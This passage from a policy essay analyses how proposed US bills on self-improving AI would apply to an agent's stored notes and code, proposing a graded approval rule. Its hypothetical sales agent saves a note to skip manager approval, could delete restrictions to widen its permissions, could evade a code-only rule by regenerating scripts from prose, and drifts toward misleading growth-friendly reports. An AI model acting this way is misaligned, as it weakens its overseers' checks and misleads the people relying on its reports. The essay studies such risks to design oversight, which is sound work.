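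Two American proposals from September 2026 are closer to law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of the most advanced AI. They define superintelligence to include any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

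The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system until a new federal department had set safety rules. Neither newspaper's account mentions an agent's memory. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes monitoring frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their lifecycle. This monitoring could extend to what a deployed agent has stored, but that is an inference.

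Representative Ro Khanna has planned a separate bill, the Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, describes it as a ban on self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. According to *美议员提出重磅法案* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家 based on a CNBC report, the bill would require regulators' approval before a model could recursively improve itself or change its own core objectives, containment mechanisms or shutdown controls.

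According to the IANS article *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty*, Khanna described his target in a television interview as "AI that can train itself" and added that nobody can build it yet. Voyager was already saving its own programs in 2023, so he probably did not mean agents like it. But a court would rely on the text of the law rather than the interview.

The broadest wording comes from a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology, whose *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* plans monitoring for "systems that can modify their own behavior". Every agent in the experiments on notes and code skills fits that description. The institute acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to oversee self-improving systems.

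### The sales report under these wordings

None of these wordings mentions an agent's notes or code skills, so applying them to the sales agent requires interpretation. The table shows what different readings would cover, with the note "skip approval when the user is in a hurry" in the last column.

| Wording | Possible reading | Fact note | Written procedure | `weekly_total` | Approval note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
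| "Improve itself" | Create a more capable AI system | No | No | No | No |
| "Improve itself" | Get better at its work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| "Modify" a system | Change the model's weights | No | No | No | No |
| "Modify" a system | Change the system's program code | No | No | Yes | No |
| "Modify" a system | Change anything that affects its behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change core objectives, containment or shutdown controls | The ordinary meaning of the words | No | No | No | Possibly |

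Only one of the six readings treats the function differently from the written procedure. A court would reach that reading by classifying the skill library as part of the system's program and the notes as data. That is a reasonable way to describe software, but the reported wording doesn't require it.

The word "improve" causes a further difficulty. The approval note makes the agent faster, but most people would say it makes the agent worse, so a developer could argue that a ban on self-improvement does not cover the note. Khanna's list avoids this problem because it depends on which part of the system changes, whether or not the change is an improvement. Someone would still have to decide whether the manager's approval counts as a containment mechanism.

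The IDAIS wording also requires both approval and assistance. The manager assisted the sales agent by pointing out that the totals were a hundred times too large, but never explicitly approved a note or a function. If "improve" means getting better at its work, the agent would need explicit approval before saving either one.

Whether the Sanders and Casar bills restrict an agent also depends on the size of its model. Suppose two companies give their agents identical notes and functions, but only one agent runs on a model above the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. On the widest reading of "modify", that agent could not save even the note "amounts are in cents" during the pause, while the other could rewrite its whole skill library.

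### Exempting both or covering both

A law could leave both kinds of memory unregulated. Storing notes or code does not change the model's weights, so regulators could concentrate on the training of new models and treat notes and functions as ordinary business software. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) warns that focusing on insignificant paths to danger could lead people to overlook the most significant ones, and that needless limits could impede work that makes AI safer. He is writing about self-improvement in general, but his warning seems especially apt for simple stored functions, such as one that adds up sales.

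An agent's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed. One coding agent refused far fewer malicious requests when it had notes from ordinary repairs in its memory. Fully exempting memory from the rules would also give developers a reason to put improvements there that they would otherwise have made by training the model.

Supporters of an exemption could reply that other laws still apply. If the sales agent leaks customers' data, the company may be liable under privacy law whether a note or a function caused the leak. This is a good answer for harms that people notice and courts can remedy, but it is less convincing for an agent that gradually removes the checks on its own work, because people rely on those checks to notice problems.

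A rule that covered both code and notes would avoid this problem, and nobody could evade the rule by rewriting code as text. It would also be consistent with theoretical results showing that text prompts can in principle specify any computation that code can.

Having a person approve each item is difficult because there are so many. ReasoningBank can write up to three notes after each task, so its 684 web tasks could have produced 2,052 notes. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 34 hours and would probably approve nearly all of them. Requiring approval would also delay corrections. After the switch to dollars, the agent could not save "amounts are in dollars" until someone approved it, and might send another wrong report in the meantime.

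The rule could instead require a log of every change to memory but approval for only a few. Logging takes little effort, but the log has to be complete. Almost any agent with computer access can write to a file, and in the deployed system that Kang audited, an ordinary file write could change the memory without being logged. An inspector who relied on that log would miss such changes.

### Covering only executable code

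A rule that covers only stored programs appears easier to enforce than one that also covers notes. Arms-control agreements often limit things that inspectors can measure, such as a missile's range and payload. An inspector could similarly list the code files in an agent's memory, but would need judgement to decide which notes change the agent's behaviour.

An agent can get around this rule without storing any code. Suppose it deletes `weekly_total` and keeps this note instead:

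*Each Monday, write a Python script that finds a region's orders for the past week, adds up the amounts and divides by 100. Run the script for each region, then delete it.*

The memory now contains only prose, but the agent still runs a program every Monday, regenerating the code from the stored routine each time. This can happen without anyone intending to evade the rules, because many written procedures already lead agents to write short scripts. A company that wanted to avoid paperwork could also tell its agent to save instructions instead of functions.

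Regenerating the code also makes the agent less reliable. If each new script is correct with probability 0.98 and the errors are independent, the chance that all 52 scripts in a year are correct is

0.98⁵² ≈ 0.35

There is therefore about a 65% chance of at least one faulty script during the year. Testing last week's script would provide little evidence about this week's, because the model may write it differently. An error in a stored function could recur every week, but a company could find it by testing the function before the first report. The rule would encourage companies to replace stored functions, which they can test in advance, with new scripts that they cannot.

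Lawmakers could close part of the gap by applying the rule to code when it runs, whether or not the agent has stored it. The harness would then check each Monday's script before running it. The rule would still not cover an agent that follows its ten written steps as separate actions, without writing a script. It would also require a check every week, while a stored function could do the same job after a single check.

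A code-only rule would also cover many harmless programs. One function might rename the report's files, and a spreadsheet macro might put the totals in the company's colours. The rule would cover both, along with `send_report`, which can leak sales figures, because all three contain executable code. If the agent saves ten functions in a month and only one can send anything outside the company, reviewing the other nine would take 2.25 to 4.5 hours, at the 15 to 30 minutes per skill that researchers needed to label published skills.

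The rule would miss the note about skipping approval. It would also have missed most of the skills that the scanner flagged in public marketplaces, because they contained only instructions.

Even so, code files have practical advantages for a regulator. A file has a clear boundary, and an inspector can check that it is identical to the approved version. Engineers can test the program on known inputs before adding it to the library. The harness can record each call with the function's version, so if `weekly_total` turns out to be wrong, the company can find every report that used it. Removing the file then stops further calls.

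Notes share some of these advantages, since a text file also has fixed content and the harness can record which notes it put in the context. But that record does not show whether the model acted on a note, and the model may have copied the note's lesson into other notes. A record of calls to stored code shows more directly what the code did.

These advantages remain despite the loophole. A company that evades the rule by regenerating its code pays for more tokens and gets less consistent results, so many companies would keep their functions and test them. It is therefore sensible to require tests for stored code. But whether an item is code is a poor guide to whether it is dangerous, because a rule based on that would cover the file-renaming function and miss the approval note.

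### Drawing the line by what an item can do

Khanna's list of objectives, containment mechanisms and shutdown controls suggests another kind of rule, which would treat an item according to what it can change and which permissions it can use, whether it is text or code.

This fits the definition in *SoK*, where Jiang and colleagues give a skill four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that chooses actions, a condition for stopping, and an interface through which an agent or program can call it. The policy can be written instructions, code, a trained controller or a mixture, so a written procedure can be a skill if it has the other three parts. *SoK* lists trust levels, sandboxing and records of origin for governing skills, and access control for stored observations. This distinction depends on the item's role, so a written skill would need the same kinds of safeguards as one in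 Python.

Ding and colleagues make a related argument for treating callable skills more strictly than advisory notes. They worry that stored information can authorize an agent's future actions. A skill drawn from one success may run later in a situation it no longer fits, so it needs stricter authorization beforehand and a way to reverse it. They propose six questions to ask about any stored item, which are answered below for the sales agent.

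| Property | Question | "Amounts are in cents" | `send_report` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | What allows it to influence an action? | The model's judgement | The agent's permission to send email |
| Scope | Who may use it, and for what? | The sales agent, for sales amounts | The sales agent, for reports to the manager |
| Mutability | Can the agent revise it? | Yes | Yes, unless the harness locks it |
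| Provenance | Where did it come from? | The manager's complaint | One successful email to the manager |
| Recoverability | Can someone undo its effects? | Mostly, by sending corrected reports | No, once a customer has read the figures |
| Actionability | Does it inform a choice or carry out an action? | It informs a choice | It carries out an action |

The function needs more control because it acts on the outside world and nobody can fully reverse the result. Both would still be true if the agent stored the routine as a note telling it to open its email program, attach the report and press Send. `weekly_total` is also code, but it only reads the database, so it needs less control than either version of the email routine.

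Ding and colleagues also see risks in text. They point out that a stored preference can silently set a tool's default options, and that an old summary can override new evidence. Their argument supports stricter rules for callable skills but doesn't support exempting notes from rules.

The main objection to a rule based on effects is that nobody can reliably predict what a note will do. A note such as "The manager likes reports that show growth" looks harmless but can lead to misleading reports. A company might also describe every item as low-risk to avoid a review, and an inspector would find it harder to disprove that description than to check whether a file contains code.

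Part of the answer is to base the decision on facts the harness can control, such as whether a note appears in every task or only in similar ones, which data a function can read, and whether the agent can email outsiders without approval. None of this requires predicting how the model will interpret the note. The growth note would still get through, but a code-only rule would also miss it.

### A graded rule

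A rule of this kind could place stored items in four grades. The examples again come from the sales agent.

| Requirement | Items | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Facts and written procedures for tasks the agent already performs | The harness records the source and date, and retrieves them only for similar tasks |
| Tests | `weekly_total` and other code that only reads data or calculates | The code gives correct results on known cases in a sandbox, without permission to change or send anything |
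| A named person's approval | `send_report`, standing instructions for every task, and changes to the code that saves or retrieves memory | The item passes any suitable tests, and the person approves a specific version and use |
| Barred to the agent | Changes to its own permissions, approval requirements, logs, admission checks or shutdown controls | Only authorized people can make these changes, outside the agent's memory |

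The note "Amounts are in cents" needs no approval, so the agent can change it to "amounts are in dollars" as soon as the manager complains. The written procedure needs no approval either, unless one of its steps involves something new, such as sending the report to a customer.

The tests for `weekly_total` should include an ordinary week, a week with refunds and a week without sales. They should also compare at least one order with the price list, which would reveal a wrong unit. A change to the database can make a correct function wrong, so the company should repeat the tests after each change. It should also repeat the comparison with the price list every Monday, in case nobody announces a change.

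The manager could approve the current version of `send_report` for two internal addresses, and the harness would block any other version or address. If a customer asked for the figures and the model tried to send them with the function, the call would fail because the customer's address wasn't approved. If the agent later edited the function or needed to add an address, the manager would have to decide again.

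Changes to memory code also need approval, because they affect which notes reach the model in every later task. Before approving one, a reviewer could compare the old and new code on tasks that were not used to choose the change.

The approval note belongs in the last grade because it would weaken a check on the agent. A filter for such notes would probably miss some, so the harness should hold every external email until the manager approves it, even if a note contains an instruction to skip this step. The bar would then work even if nobody recognized the note. The manager could still change the policy for urgent emails in the harness's settings, which the agent cannot edit.

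A function must be in at least as strict a grade as any function it calls. If the grades run from 1 for no approval to 4 for barred, and *f* calls the functions *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, then

grade(*f*) = max{own(*f*), grade(*f*₁), …, grade(*f*ₙ)}

Here own(*f*) is the grade the function would have without those calls. `weekly_report` is in grade 2 if it only calls `weekly_total`, but moves to grade 3 if the agent adds a call to `send_report`. Without this rule, the agent could hide a call that sends email inside a function that had passed only the tests for calculations.

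No similar formula works for notes. A note with a customer's address and a note advising the agent to keep customers informed may each be harmless, but together they could lead the model to send sales figures. The harness therefore has to check permissions when the agent acts as well as when it saves an item.

Checking permissions at that point greatly reduces the benefit of regenerating code. A script the agent writes from a note would run with the same limits as a stored function of the same kind. It could read the sales database but not email a customer without approval. The agent could still avoid the tests for stored code, so a new script should run in a sandbox with read-only access, and the company should require a tested function for important results.

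The graded rule would also take less time than reviewing everything. Suppose an agent saves 100 items in a year: 80 ordinary notes, 15 functions that only read data, three functions that send something outside the company, and two standing instructions. If each review takes 15 to 30 minutes, the three other rules that require review compare as follows.

| Rule | Items a person reviews | Hours per year |
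|---|---|---|
| Review all notes and code | 100 | 25 to 50 |
| Review all code | 18 | 4.5 to 9 |
| Graded rule | 5 | 1.25 to 2.5 |

Reviewing all code takes more time than following the graded rule and still misses the two standing instructions. The example leaves out the cost of writing tests and setting up permissions, which could be high for a small company.

### Withdrawal and enforcement

An agent should be free to stop using a function it suspects is faulty. The harness can then block further calls until someone repairs or replaces the function. Deleting a note needs more care, because the note may contain a restriction. If the agent deleted "never send sales figures to customers", it would expand its own permissions. The harness should keep such restrictions somewhere the agent cannot edit.

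Withdrawing a function also requires a record of what it did. Ding and colleagues argue that commitments outside the agent must remain traceable to the stored information that authorized them. If `send_report` leaks figures, the company needs to know which version ran, who received the email and which approval covered it. The company can then warn the recipients and look for other functions with the same fault.

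Many current systems could not easily meet these requirements. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works and found more research on accumulating and retrieving stored information than on governing, recovering or removing it. They describe rollback as the rarest capability and warn that it gives attackers another opportunity. An attacker might, for example, restore an old version of `send_report` that accepts any address. Restoring a version should therefore require the same approval as installing a new one.

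Without listing every kind of note and function, a law could state which changes an agent may never make, require approval for irreversible actions, and leave the tests for each industry to technical standards. It could also limit these duties to agents that handle sensitive data or run on the most capable models, so that a shop with a simple assistant would not need compliance staff.

Khanna's planned bill provides for some of the institutions that could enforce such a rule. According to IT之家, each frontier AI laboratory would have an independent auditor who reports to a new federal agency. An auditor could test the rule, for example by trying to save a barred item or checking whether an ordinary file write bypasses the log. The bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, emergency shutdown switches, logging or containment systems. A graded rule needs a similar ban,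 because restrictions on the agent achieve little if its operator can quietly switch them off.

None of these safeguards would reliably detect the note about growth, which gives the agent no new permissions. Someone would have to notice the pattern across several reports, and the manager may not be the best person to do that because they like reports that show growth.
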